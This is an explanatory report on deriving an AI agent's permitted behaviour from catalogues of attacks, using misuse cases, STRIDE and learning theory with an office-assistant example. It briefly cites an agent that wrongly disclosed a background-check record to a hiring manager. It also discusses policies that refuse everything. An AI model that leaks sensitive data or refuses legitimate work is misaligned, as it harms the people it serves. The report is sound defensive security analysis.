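# Can an agent's intended behaviour be recovered from a catalogue of attacks against it?

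## What it means to recover intent from a list of attacks

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as sending mail, moving files or running code. Before an organisation gives an agent access to its mailboxes, someone has to decide what the agent may and may not do. One common way is to collect known or imagined attacks and write a rule against each. If the rules work, they stop the attacks on the list. It is harder to tell whether they also match what the designer wanted from the agent, and how much of that intention can be recovered from the list.

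Attacks are a useful starting point because people often find it easier to say what a system must not do than what it should do. Someone who would struggle to describe every acceptable email can often immediately name one that would get them fired. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl observe that the people who commission a system seldom state security requirements directly, but do worry about what should not happen. Misuse cases (structured accounts of a hostile actor's interaction with a system) put those worries in writing, and so capture requirements in what Sindre and Opdahl call "negative space".

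### Agents, intentions and attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary entry, *Agent*, that includes the definition "a program acting on behalf of a person or organization", which covers a great deal of ordinary software. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is narrower. It describes agent systems that can plan and take actions with real-world effects, and that consist of at least one generative AI model and software that equips the model with tools. The *Agentic AI addendum* from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency adds that the agent acts within assigned permissions and constraints. A list of attacks is one possible source for those permissions.

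Intended behaviour is what the designer wants the agent to be allowed to do, to refuse and to do without fail, whether or not anyone has written it down. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), which classifies the ways AI systems handle their users' wishes, defines intent as the condition that a person's desire or intention places on what a system is to bring about. It also distinguishes gaps in the intent from gaps in its expression, and this distinction applies to designers too. If a designer has a firm view but has never stated it, there is something to recover, but no method can recover intent on a matter the designer never considered.

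Even a short request that looks clear can be ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Applied to 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both programs look right, and only the user can say which one is. Lahiri treats this dependence on the user as the central difficulty in checking any specification.

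Intended behaviour consists of what the agent may do, what it must refuse, and what it must do. The duties are easy to overlook in security work, as another of Lahiri's examples shows. A specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because it limits what the result may contain without requiring it to contain anything. Similarly, an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. Security engineers do recognise such duties. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a system as available only if it provides its services, according to its design, whenever users request them.

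Shirey's glossary also defines an attack, as an intentional act by which someone tries to evade a system's security services and violate its security policy. Under that definition, the policy has to exist before anyone can recognise an attack, so deriving the policy from attacks would be circular. To avoid this, this report defines an attack as a described attempt by some party to make the agent do something the designer does not want, whether or not a written policy forbids it. (A threat is more general. It is a way in which an asset could be harmed, and an attack carries one out.) Each attack on a list then records one small piece of the designer's intent, which is that the agent should refuse that attempt.

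An attack catalogue is a finite list of known or imagined attacks, usually sorted into classes. NIST publishes one for machine learning, a taxonomy that also includes measures against the attacks. An attack-derived policy is a set of rules for the agent that a person or program has produced from such a catalogue.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. After the agent finishes a task, a language model judge reads the whole record of what the agent did. If the judge finds that the agent did harm, a second component turns the failure into a reusable rule that leaves out the attack's particular wording. Each rule has a name, a description of the weakness, a scope, a set of warning signs, a set of responses and a note on how the harm came about. Before later tasks, the system looks up the most relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions. Runs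 in which the agent behaved well or refused add nothing to the rule library.

A policy derived from a catalogue of attacks applies to everything the agent might do, even if the catalogue is short. A lecture on Chalmers University of Technology's *Security Policies* course page quotes Matt Bishop's textbook definition, in which a security policy divides all the states of a system into authorised and unauthorised ones. This includes states that nobody thought about, so if the rules only prohibit things, anything they don't mention is permitted.

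### An office assistant with sixty decisions

Suppose a company's office assistant is an agent that can send 5 kinds of document to 12 kinds of recipient. The recipients are the user's manager, teammates, other departments, the payroll office, the IT desk, the board, the outside accountant, customers, suppliers, job applicants, journalists and unknown outside addresses. That makes 60 document-recipient pairs, of which the designer wants 20 allowed and 40 refused.

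| Kind of document | Pairs the designer wants allowed | Pairs the designer wants refused | Attacks in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brochures | 12 (everyone) | 0 | 0 |
| Project reports | 4 (manager, teammates, other departments, board) | 8 | 0 |
| Contracts | 2 (board, outside accountant) | 10 | 0 |
| Payroll files | 2 (payroll office, outside accountant) | 10 | 3 |
| Password lists | 0 | 12 | 3 |
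| Total | 20 | 40 | 6 |

The designer also wants one thing done without fail: every Friday the assistant must send the weekly project report to the manager.

The catalogue lists six attacks, each targeting a different pair of file type and recipient. Three target payroll files, one each for a journalist, a supplier and an unknown outside address. The other three target password lists, one each for a supplier, an unknown outside address and a caller who claims to be from the IT desk. The catalogue lists no attacks on contracts or project reports.

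Real agents face decisions like this. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruiter who asks an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds a background-check record among the recruiter's files and includes it in the message. The recruiter already had access to the record, and the hiring manager should have received an update, but the record should not have gone to the hiring manager. The verdict therefore depends on the item and the recipient together. No attacker was involved, so the example also shows that an agent can do what its designer wanted it to refuse without being tricked.

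The office example is still simpler than a real office. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in simulated companies, draws on a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which describes a flow of information by five things: who the data is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of data it is, and the terms on which it is shared. The office example varies only the type of data and the recipient. It also assumes that the designer has a settled view on all 60 pairs, which few real designers would have.

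Policy mining is an established technique in access control for working out rules from records. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) describes a program that receives either the full table of who may do what or a log of past requests with the decision on each. In the office, that would mean all 60 verdicts or a log with both yeses and noes, whereas the catalogue contains only six noes.

### Two errors and two measures

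A policy for the assistant can wrongly permit a pair that the designer wanted refused, or wrongly refuse one that the designer wanted allowed. Legal philosophers know both errors well. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, measures a rule against its background justification, the purpose it serves. He gives the example of a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed". The rule is over-inclusive because it needlessly keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about bears and pigs.

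Two measures describe how much a policy stops. Catalogue coverage is the share of catalogued attacks that the policy stops. Intent coverage is the share of everything the designer wanted refused that the policy refuses. If C is the set of catalogued attacks, R the set of pairs the designer wants refused and B the set of pairs the policy blocks, then (with each attack standing for one pair):

catalogue coverage = |B ∩ C| / |C|

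intent coverage = |B ∩ R| / |R|

The numerators of catalogue coverage and intent coverage have the same form but are different quantities. Anyone can compute catalogue coverage from the list alone. Computing intent coverage requires R, most of which, in practice, the designer knows but has not written down.

Here are three of the 2⁵⁴ policies that stop all six attacks.

| Policy | Catalogue coverage | Intent coverage | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly refused |
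|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block just the 6 attacks | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 34 | 0 |
| Block all payroll files and password lists | 6 of 6 (100%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 18 | 2 |
| Block everything | 6 of 6 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 | 20 |

Every policy in the table has perfect catalogue coverage, so coverage cannot help anyone choose between them. The policy that blocks just the six attacks lets the assistant send contracts to journalists. The broader policy stops the assistant from sending payroll files to the payroll office. Blocking everything scores perfectly on both measures but makes the assistant useless.

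Because of that last row, intent coverage is never enough by itself. Le and colleagues make the same point about agents under attack, noting that refusing every request reduces both attack success and usefulness to zero. They therefore define the designer's problem as making harmful runs as rare as possible while keeping the agent's usefulness within a set fraction of what it was without any defence.

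Researchers who mine access policies also count the two errors separately. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) calls them over-assignments and under-assignments, and divides each by the number of permissions the mined policy grants. The policy that blocks only the six attacks grants 54 pairs, of which 34 (63%) are over-assignments. The same 34 mistakes make up 85% of the designer's 40 refusals, so an error percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator.

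These counts also give every pair equal weight. A designer might care more about one password list reaching the wrong person than about ten misdirected project reports, and the table doesn't reflect that.

The table also doesn't contain the Friday report. Blocking everything prevents the report, and the other two policies permit it but don't ensure that the agent sends it, so a duty needs its own check. Fu and colleagues include one in their test by dividing what the agent retrieves into entries essential to the task and entries too sensitive for the recipient. They then separately score the share of sensitive entries disclosed and the share of essential entries delivered.

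### What counts as recovering intent

"Recover" can mean at least three things here, and a catalogue might do well on one and badly on another.

The broadest standard requires matching the designer's verdict on every case. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) applies it to language models that write access rules, rebuilding the full permission table from the rules and comparing each cell with the true table. Blocking only the six catalogued attacks would get 26 of the office's 60 cells right, made up of the 20 allowed pairs and the 6 attacks.

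A designer may reasonably settle for the right verdict on the cases that will arise. Suppose that in its first year the assistant meets only 23 of the 60 pairs: the 20 the designer allows and 3 of the catalogued attacks. The policy that blocks the six attacks then makes no mistakes, though it is wrong about 34 pairs that never came up. But if someone asks every month to send a contract to a supplier, which is one of those 34 pairs, the same policy fails every month. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) uses both standards, comparing a mined policy with the original policy and with the log of requests people made.

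Software engineers have a similar choice. Lahiri distinguishes three ways to check a program: tests cover finitely many inputs, runtime checks cover every execution in use, and proofs cover all possible inputs. A catalogue of attacks resembles a set of tests, except that every test in it is an attempt at harm.

Some of "the cases that will arise" depend on the policy. An office's ordinary mail may look much the same from year to year, but attackers look for whatever the rules leave open. A supplier who cannot get the payroll file may try for the contracts. Le and colleagues' model allows for this, since the adversary's next attempt can depend on everything that has happened so far. So a policy that handles last year's cases as the designer would can, by doing so, change which cases arise this year.

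The third meaning is finding the reason behind the verdicts. In *Policies and Channels*, a set of lecture slides on computer security, Young (2020) distinguishes a policy from its metapolicy, the security goal in its most abstract form. For example, a university may forbid using students' social security numbers in documents and require old files that contain them to be destroyed or locked away. The metapolicy is that the numbers should be protected from disclosure. Young notes that a policy often makes no sense to someone who doesn't know the metapolicy.

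Reasons matter most for new cases. Suppose the company starts to store employees' sickness notes, a sixth kind of document, which adds 12 pairs. Even a perfect copy of the original 60 verdicts doesn't cover these pairs. Knowing the reason for a verdict might help, but the same verdict can have several possible reasons. The designer may want payroll files kept from suppliers because pay is private, or because a rival firm could use the figures to poach staff. Only the privacy reason also applies to sickness notes, since they are of little use to a rival.

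Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this concern as a reason for moving away from lists of rules. *Claude's Constitution* grants that clear rules are more predictable and make it harder to manipulate a model into bad behaviour, but objects that they often fail to anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them where they do not serve their goal. Anthropic's announcement of the document, *Claude's new constitution*, argues that models need to understand both what behaviour their developers want and why. This supports stating reasons outright, but does not show whether anyone can infer them from a list of attacks.

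Different kinds of evidence bear on these three meanings. A formal result about what a finite list can determine covers every possible case, including the many that an actual office will never meet. Experiments with agents and records of incidents cover only cases that somebody tried or that happened and were noticed, so they are more informative about performance in use. Studies of human analysts concern an earlier step, how much gets onto the list. Reasons are the hardest to test from outside. The closest thing to a test uses a held-out attack class. The experimenter keeps one class of attacks out of the material used to make the policy, then tries those attacks on the agent. A policy that rests on the designer's reasons ought to stop at least some of them. Passing is only indirect evidence, though, because a policy that blocks everything would also pass.

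## How engineers turn attacks into requirements

Security engineers were deriving requirements from attacks long before there were AI agents to restrict. Their methods include steps beyond writing a rule against each attack, and designers express much of their intent in those steps.

Two of the methods adapt the use case, a description of one complete way of using a system, such as withdrawing cash from a machine or deleting a file. Software teams write use cases early in a project to agree on what the system should do. Each is usually a short text in plain language, with a diagram in which stick figures represent the people or systems involved (the actors) and ovals represent what they do.

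### Abuse cases

In the late 1990s, programmers who knew little about security had to build software that needed it, and specialists' mathematical models were too subtle for them. In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) proposed a simpler tool, the abuse case. It has the format of a use case, but the interaction ends in actual harm to the system, one of the actors or another stakeholder. If an intruder learns the secret key to a conversation, McDermott and Fox don't yet count that as an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to reveal or change anything. They do count it once the intruder posts the key on a public website.

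Their worked example is an online laboratory where students practise attacking and defending computers. The analyst builds the abuse cases one step behind the use cases. The analyst first adds a malicious version of each actor who might do harm, such as a "Malicious Student" who tries to copy other people's work. The analyst then adds outsiders and describes their resources, skills and aims. A "Script Kiddie" relies on other people's tools and spends about 24 hours on a target. A "Nazgul" works for an organisation with a budget for doing harm, and may spend 90 days. The analyst names and describes the harmful interactions open to each actor, then asks users and customers whether anything critical is missing.

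The profiles affect what counts as an adequate defence. McDermott and Fox suggest, for example, that a 40-bit encryption key might be enough against a Script Kiddie but not against a Nazgul.

An abuse case is also more general than a typical entry in an attack catalogue. Nobody knows in advance where a system's flaws will be, so the analyst describes a family of interactions that lead to the same harm and records the range of privileges an attacker might abuse. In the laboratory, an outsider could read the exercises by taking over anything from a student's session to the administrator's account.

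### Misuse cases

Sindre and Opdahl's misuse cases, first proposed in 2000, are similar to McDermott and Fox's abuse cases. A misuse case is the inverse of a use case. A use case produces something of value for the user, while a misuse case is a complete sequence of actions that results in a loss for the organisation or another stakeholder. McDermott and Fox keep abuse cases in separate diagrams. Because attackers can often do harm with a system's normal functions, Sindre and Opdahl put use cases and misuse cases in one diagram, with the misuse cases in inverted colours. In their example of an online shop, an attacker floods the system by using its customer registration.

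Lines in the diagram connect use cases and misuse cases. Sindre and Opdahl originally labelled these lines "prevents" and "detects", but later adopted two relations from Alexander's *Misuse Cases* (2003), in which a misuse case *threatens* a use case and a use case *mitigates* a misuse case. Røstad, in *An extended misuse case notation*, prefers the softer "mitigates" because a countermeasure is unlikely to remove a threat entirely.

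Alexander compares the result to a game of chess. A thief threatens the driver's use of a car, so the designers add a lock. The thief then breaks in and shorts the ignition, so the designers lock the transmission or require a digital code from the key. Each countermeasure is a new function of the car, and a thief may find a way around it too.

Sindre and Opdahl (2005), in *Eliciting security requirements with misuse cases*, set out a procedure with five steps:

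1. Identify the system's critical assets.
2. Define security goals for each asset.
3. Identify threats to each goal, by considering who might want to harm the system.
4. Analyse the risks that the threats pose.
5. Define security requirements to deal with those risks.

Threats do not appear until step 3. The use cases come earlier because, as Sindre and Opdahl wrote in 2001, "if there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse".

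### One attack on the office assistant

The office assistant's catalogue includes an attack by a caller who claims to be from the IT desk and wants the password list. Sindre and Opdahl's template for misuse cases has around twenty fields, many of which can stay empty early in a project. Here are the main fields, filled in for this attack.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Obtain the password list by posing as the IT desk |
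| Misuser profile | An outsider with little technical skill and a confident manner |
| Preconditions | The assistant can read the password list, and takes a caller's word for who they are |
| Assumption | The caller knows or guesses that the list exists |
| Basic path | The caller says the IT desk needs the list for an urgent repair. The assistant records the caller as the IT desk and sends the list |
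| Alternative path | The caller really does work at the IT desk, and wants to read colleagues' mail |
| Capture points | Call back on the desk's internal number; block any message that contains a password list; remove the assistant's access to the list |
| Worst-case threat | The caller can log in as any employee, and nobody ever notices |
| Wanted prevention guarantee | Nobody obtains a password list through the assistant |
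| Related business rule | Employees do not share passwords with anyone, including the IT desk |
| Stakeholders and risks | Employees lose their privacy; the company loses money and its customers' confidence |

The basic path ends with the attacker's success. Capture points are places where the system could prevent or detect the misuse, and the wanted guarantee is the outcome the owner wants, without any commitment to how the system achieves it. Sindre and Opdahl use a rough guideline to separate requirements from design. The fact that the customer does not want something to happen is a requirement, while the way to prevent it is a design decision. The capture points are therefore only options, and the requirement comes from the guarantee:

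*The assistant shall not send a password list to any recipient.*

This sentence determines the answer for 12 of the 60 document-recipient pairs, although only three of the catalogued attacks involve password lists. Alone, it has an intent coverage of 12 out of 40 (30%) and causes no wrong refusals.

The step from one attack to 12 pairs depends on the guarantee and the business rule, neither of which can be inferred from the attack. An engineer who saw only the basic path might reasonably conclude that the assistant was too trusting, and require it to call the IT desk back before sending the list. That would stop the caller in the catalogue, but a genuine IT technician could still get everyone's passwords, which the designer wanted to prevent.

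### STRIDE and attack trees

STRIDE, a popular method that Microsoft developed, comes with its own categories of threat, so it might seem to need less from the designer. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe its four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*.

The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves between external entities (such as users), processes (running software) and data stores. The analyst also writes down security assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen in on the network.

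Next, the analyst matches each element of the diagram with the kinds of threat that can affect it. There are six, and their initials spell the method's name:

- Spoofing is passing oneself off as another user or program.
- Tampering is changing data or other resources illegitimately.
- Repudiation is denying that one did something.
- Information disclosure is obtaining private information that one should not have.
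- Denial of service is making a resource unavailable to its intended users.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining access to resources that the system normally protects.

A fixed table lists the threats that apply to each type of element. Spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities, all six kinds of threat apply to processes, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores. For the office assistant, a minimal diagram might contain the caller, the assistant, the password file and the outgoing mail. The analyst then has 2 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 14 combinations to examine. One of them is denial of service against the outgoing mail, which could lead the analyst to consider the Friday report even though no attack in the catalogue concerns it.

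In the third step, the analyst looks up each combination in a threat tree, a branching checklist of more concrete threats. The standard reference book on STRIDE contains 12 of these trees. The analyst keeps only the threats that apply under the assumptions from the first step and, finally, documents them. STRIDE has no required format for this, so Scandariato and colleagues used Sindre and Opdahl's misuse-case template, whose capture points suggest possible security requirements.

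Attack trees are a related technique for breaking down a single threat. The attacker's goal is at the root, and the branches are ways to reach it. At an OR node any one branch is enough, while at an AND node the attacker needs all of them. To get the password list, for example, someone might pose as the IT desk or bribe an employee, and posing as the IT desk might require both a plausible story and a way to contact the assistant. Sindre and Opdahl note that their diagrams can show OR nodes as more specific versions of a misuse case but have no explicit way to show AND nodes. Røstad recommends using misuse cases as a starting point for attack trees, which can give a fuller picture of the threats.

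### Goals come before threats

STRIDE's categories still don't settle which events the designer would object to. Several of the definitions assume this is already known, since they refer to information that someone should not have or to a resource's intended users. If the office assistant sends a payroll file to the outside accountant and another to a supplier, a file leaves the company both times. Only someone who knows that the accountant should have the file can tell which of the two is information disclosure.

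In practice, analysts start with a good deal of this knowledge. Scandariato and colleagues gave their students about 50 pages of documentation on the system they were to analyse, including its business goals, its users, 30 use cases and diagrams of its architecture. An early Microsoft tool generated threats automatically from a data-flow diagram, but the user then had to prune a very long list. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, recommends documenting how people use an application before looking for threats. The documentation includes "trust levels", the access rights that the application will grant to outsiders. For the office assistant, those rights would include part of the table that an attack-derived policy is meant to recover.

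Dashti and Radomirović (2018) argue in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases* that engineers cannot elicit security objectives through misuse cases, because nobody can identify a misuse unless the objectives already exist, implicitly or explicitly. Engineers can, however, elicit the functions that a system needs to meet those objectives.

Their example is a political party's website that shows an error when someone tries to register an email address that already has an account. An adversary enters a public figure's address, sees the error and learns that the person is probably a supporter. Every part of the website has worked as designed. This is a misuse only because the party wants membership to stay private, and a club that publishes its member list would have no reason to mind.

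I think the word "implicitly" is important in this argument, though.

 

The party may never have written down that membership is private, and may have realised it cared only when somebody described the attack. Sindre and Opdahl suggest that writing misuse cases can give analysts new ideas, and that linking each case to the business rules it breaks may expose rules that are too weak. So an attack can reveal an intention the designer has never stated, provided the designer is there to react to the attack.

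Someone who receives only the finished attacks lacks several things, including a designer to ask and the list of assets. An analyst following the five steps would have listed contracts and project reports as assets and looked for threats to them. None of the six catalogued attacks involves either kind of document, yet the two account for 18 of the designer's 40 refusals.

The use cases are missing too. The three payroll attacks come from a journalist, a supplier and an unknown outside address, which might suggest a rule against sending payroll files outside the company. That rule wrongly blocks the outside accountant and wrongly allows five internal recipients: the manager, teammates, other departments, the IT desk and the board. A use case for the accountant's work would have prevented the first mistake, and a security goal limiting payroll files to people who process pay would have prevented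 the other five.

Finished attacks also leave out the choice between remedies. Dashti and Radomirović describe a news site where trolls post abusive comments. The site could make commenters log in, or have its reporters approve comments before they appear. Approval would add to the reporters' workload and let them silence their critics, which creates another misuse case. Dashti and Radomirović argue that requirements engineers cannot make this choice alone, because it depends on what the site's owners are willing to give up.

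Dashti and Radomirović use the term "orphan" misuse cases for attacks that people copy from general lists without connecting them to anything the system does. Command injection, in which an attacker smuggles instructions into a program's input, threatens so many systems that we learn little about any particular one by listing it. When the researchers told their students that every misuse case must include one of the system's use cases, the students stopped reciting the names of attacks and began to think about the system. This is a classroom observation, and the researchers leave a proper evaluation to future work.

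Other researchers have tried to make the missing goals explicit. Okubo, Taguchi and colleagues (2014), in *MASG*, observe that misuse cases require expertise about assets and security goals, and add both to the diagrams to help inexperienced analysts. *A Model Transformation from Misuse Cases to Secure Tropos* describes rules for translating misuse-case models into a goal-modelling language to capture the reasons for security decisions. However, these rules start from a full misuse-case model, which contains much more than a list of attacks.

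### What the methods offer, and where they stop

None of this is a criticism of the methods as their authors present them. Sindre and Opdahl offer misuse cases as a supplement to use cases, which are good at capturing what a system should do but poor at capturing what it should prevent. *Defining Security Requirements Through Misuse Actions* similarly argues for starting with threats, because there are many possible security policies, it is often unclear which ones a system needs, and understanding the threats helps engineers choose.

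Attacks can also help check an existing policy. McDermott and Fox warn that specialists may spend a long time adapting a mathematical security model to a customer's business and then find that the resulting policy is not what the users intended. Because an abuse case describes harm in the users' own terms, users can say much earlier which threats they want the system to counter.

Keeping the misuse cases after the requirements are finished also lets later engineers see why each defence exists. Sindre and Opdahl imagine a team that chose a cheap, weak defence because an attack seemed unlikely. If someone then publishes instructions for the attack, the team can raise its estimate of the risk and trace which parts of the design to review.

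McDermott and Fox make their models "ambiguous and incomplete" on purpose, and consider them unfit for systems that need high assurance. By 2001 Sindre and Opdahl had tried their template only on small examples, and they did not regard misuse cases as a complete method for requirements. *Alignment of Misuse Cases with Security Risk Management* (Matulevicius, Mayer and Heymans, 2008) criticises misuse cases for lacking a precise process and for using concepts so general that people misinterpret them. Røstad considers a complete overview of all risks infeasible. Scandariato and colleagues found that analysts using STRIDE overlooked many threats.

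Some of the gaps led to extensions. Røstad added insiders and vulnerabilities to the notation after work on access to patient records in hospitals. Staff can normally open only the records their role and ward entitle them to, but in an emergency they can override the control, because there may be no time to register the patient. The override has to be available at all times, so a curious employee can use it to snoop. Forbidding the override would stop the snooping but also block doctors who urgently need a record. In Røstad's model, the hospital instead mitigates the misuse by auditing who uses the override and training staff. The snooper and the doctor perform the same action in the system, so a rule based only on the action cannot match the hospital's intent.

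Harm also occurs without an attacker. Alexander suggests treating bad weather as an actor that "intends" to make a car skid, since people are good at reasoning about hostile intentions, and treats failing brakes and confused novices the same way. Van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, starts instead from the goals and looks for obstacles to them and for the "anti-goals" of attackers. Alexander also points out that in traditional failure analysis nobody works on the failures that nobody imagined, a limit that applies equally to attacks.

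In Alexander's diagrams, a security measure can itself be a threat. If the controls on a web portal are too strict, lawful users become frustrated and go elsewhere, so the controls threaten the use they were meant to protect. Engineers can therefore record wrongful refusals alongside attacks. In the office, a rule that blocked all outgoing mail would threaten the Friday report, but the analyst could show this threat only if the report was already in the diagram as a use case.

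## What a list of forbidden examples can determine

The engineering methods depend on a designer who can answer questions. Suppose instead that someone has only the six finished attacks on the office assistant and must work out the other 54 verdicts from them. This is a problem of learning from examples, which computer scientists have studied since the 1960s. This case is unusual because all the examples are of one kind, pairs that the designer wants refused.

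Each of those verdicts could go either way, so 2⁵⁴ policies (about 18 quadrillion) are consistent with the catalogue. Counting these policies doesn't help to choose between them, because exactly half forbid sending a contract to a journalist, which the designer wants forbidden, and half forbid sending a brochure to a customer, which the designer wants allowed.

### The range of consistent policies

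*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) introduced a way to keep track of such a range. A version space is the set of all candidate rules that agree with the examples so far. The method starts with every candidate and eliminates the ones that conflict with each new example. A program can store just the narrowest and broadest remaining candidates instead of listing them all. In the office, the narrowest policy refuses only the six attacks and the broadest refuses everything.

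With a seventh attack, such as a supplier asking for a contract, the narrowest policy would refuse seven pairs instead of six. The broadest policy would not change, because refusing everything is consistent with any attack, and only an example of something allowed can rule it out. Even a catalogue of all 40 pairs that the designer wants refused would leave 2²⁰ possible policies, or about a million, because it would not show which of the other 20 pairs to allow.

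The method also cannot tolerate mistakes in the catalogue. Version spaces admit only candidates strictly consistent with the data, which *Generalizing Version Spaces* calls a fundamental limitation. If an analyst wrongly listed the outside accountant's request for payroll files as an attack, the method would permanently eliminate the designer's real policy.

### Why the learner needs assumptions

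The learner has to assume something about the form of the policy to conclude anything about the 54 open pairs. It might assume, for example, that the designer decides by document kind alone, so that all 12 pairs for a kind get the same verdict. Only 2⁵ = 32 policies are then possible. The six attacks show that the designer bans payroll files and password lists, which leaves eight policies, one for each way of deciding about brochures, project reports and contracts.

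E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 how much depends on such assumptions when a learner gets only one kind of example. He asked how anyone could learn a language from correct sentences alone. In his model, the learner receives the members of an unknown set one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every member eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses what the whole set is. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is the same and correct.

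Gold proved that no learner can succeed with every candidate if the candidates include all finite sets and at least one infinite set. To see why, suppose an agent writes free text, and its designer either forbids a finite list of messages or bans every message that contains a password. Suppose also that some learner can identify every finite list. An opponent repeatedly shows this learner one message with a password until the learner guesses that only this message is forbidden. The opponent then adds a second message until the learner guesses that only those two are forbidden, and continues through all the messages with passwords. If the designer has banned every message with a password, all the examples are correct, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

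The office has only 60 pairs, so Gold's theorem doesn't rule out success there. A learner who always guesses "exactly the pairs I have seen" would be right once all 40 refusals had appeared, but couldn't know that the fortieth was the last. The theorem is more relevant to agents that write their own messages or run code, because they have far more possible actions.

This result is easy to overinterpret, though. Johnson (2004), who discusses the theorem's use in arguments for innate knowledge of language, notes that views differ about exactly what it shows. Gold's standard is also very demanding. The learner must end up exactly right whatever the order of the examples, but a designer might be satisfied with a policy that is almost always nearly right.

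### Learning with errors in one direction

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defines a weaker standard of this kind. The learner receives random examples without knowing how often each one occurs. With high probability, it must find a rule that covers nothing outside the true set and misses only a small share of what is inside it, weighted by how often each case occurs. Valiant calls this one-sided error learning. Here the true set is everything the designer wants the agent to refuse, and the attacks are examples from it. A policy with one-sided error would occasionally permit something it should refuse, but would never refuse something it should permit.

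Valiant proved that for some kinds of rule, a learner can meet this standard using only examples from inside the set. In one kind, the agent refuses a case exactly when the case meets every condition on a list. Each condition joins simple facts or their opposites with "or", up to a fixed number. The learner starts with every possible condition of this kind. Some of them contradict each other, so no case can meet them all, and the policy at first refuses nothing. The learner then deletes every condition that any of the examples fails to meet.

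In the office example, suppose the assistant records three facts about a request: whether the document is a payroll file, whether it is a password list, and whether the recipient is outside the company. Suppose also that each condition can join up to two of these facts. Five of the six attacks meet the starting condition "payroll file or outside recipient", but the request for the password list in the IT desk's name does not, so the learner deletes that condition. All six attacks meet "payroll file or password list", so the learner keeps it. Together, the remaining conditions give a simple policy of refusing password lists to everyone and payroll files to anyone outside the company.

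That policy blocks 18 pairs, three times as many as the catalogue contains, and the designer wants all of them refused except sending payroll files to the outside accountant. Valiant's guarantee against wrongful refusals fails here because it requires the true policy to be one of the candidates. No rule that uses only these three facts can distinguish the accountant from a supplier.

Natarajan worked out exactly which families of candidates allow learning with one-sided error. *Some Results on Learning* (1989) gives two requirements: the number of candidates must not grow too quickly as the cases become longer to describe, and the family must be closed under intersection, meaning that wherever two candidates overlap, the overlap is also a candidate.

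The learner then picks the smallest candidate that contains all the attacks. Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990), in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, call this the Closure algorithm and credit it to a 1987 paper by Natarajan. The smallest candidate is the overlap of all the candidates that contain every attack. If the designer's true refused set is a candidate, it is one of those, so the overlap lies inside it and the learned policy refuses only what the designer wanted refused.

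Without closure, the learner may have no safe choice. Suppose the designer has banned either one kind of document or one recipient, and the only known attack is a journalist's request for a payroll file. The designer may have banned payroll files or all mail to journalists. If the learner wrongly guesses payroll files, the payroll office loses access to its own files, and if it wrongly guesses journalists, they stop receiving brochures. Refusing only to send payroll files to journalists would be safe in both cases, but that narrower ban isn't one of the candidates.

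This is a practical difficulty because people usually write security policies as lists of prohibitions, any one of which is enough to block a request. *Proper Learning of k-term DNF Formulas from Satisfying Assignments* notes that Natarajan's result rules out efficient learning for several types of such lists, if the learner must produce a list of the same type and never refuse wrongly. One type is lists limited to a fixed number of prohibitions, when the limit is two or more. With a limit of two, for example, describing the requests that two lists both block can require four prohibitions, so this type isn't closed under intersection.

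A learner can get around this by allowing more candidates. For instance, Valiant's lists of conditions can express any policy with at most two prohibitions, including the one about password lists and outside recipients. Helmbold and colleagues point out that a learner can always extend a family to one closed under intersection, but the larger family may be much more complex and so require many more examples.

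Valiant's paper also shows that a learner can recover a list of prohibitions from examples of *allowed* behaviour alone, if each prohibition combines at most a fixed number of facts. The errors are then reversed, so the learned policy may refuse too much but never wrongly permits anything. For this common form of policy, a log of legitimate requests would therefore be more useful to the learner than a catalogue of attacks.

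Exceptions are another reason to want both kinds of example. Helmbold and colleagues study rules such as "refuse these cases, except those, except for these others". Their method finds the smallest candidate that covers the refused examples. If that candidate also covers some allowed examples, the method finds the smallest candidate that covers those and subtracts it from the first. A learner who has only attacks has no allowed examples to check, and so never has a reason to add an exception.

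### How many attacks are enough

We can also calculate how many attacks a learner needs. Suppose attacks arrive independently and at random, and call a policy bad if it would let through more than a share ε of them. A bad policy has a chance of less than 1 − ε of stopping any one attack, so its chance of stopping all m attacks in a catalogue is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If H is the set of candidate policies and |H| is their number, the chance that any bad policy stops all m attacks is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, the learner needs

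m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

attacks. Natarajan derives the same bound, with a single number in place of both ε and δ.

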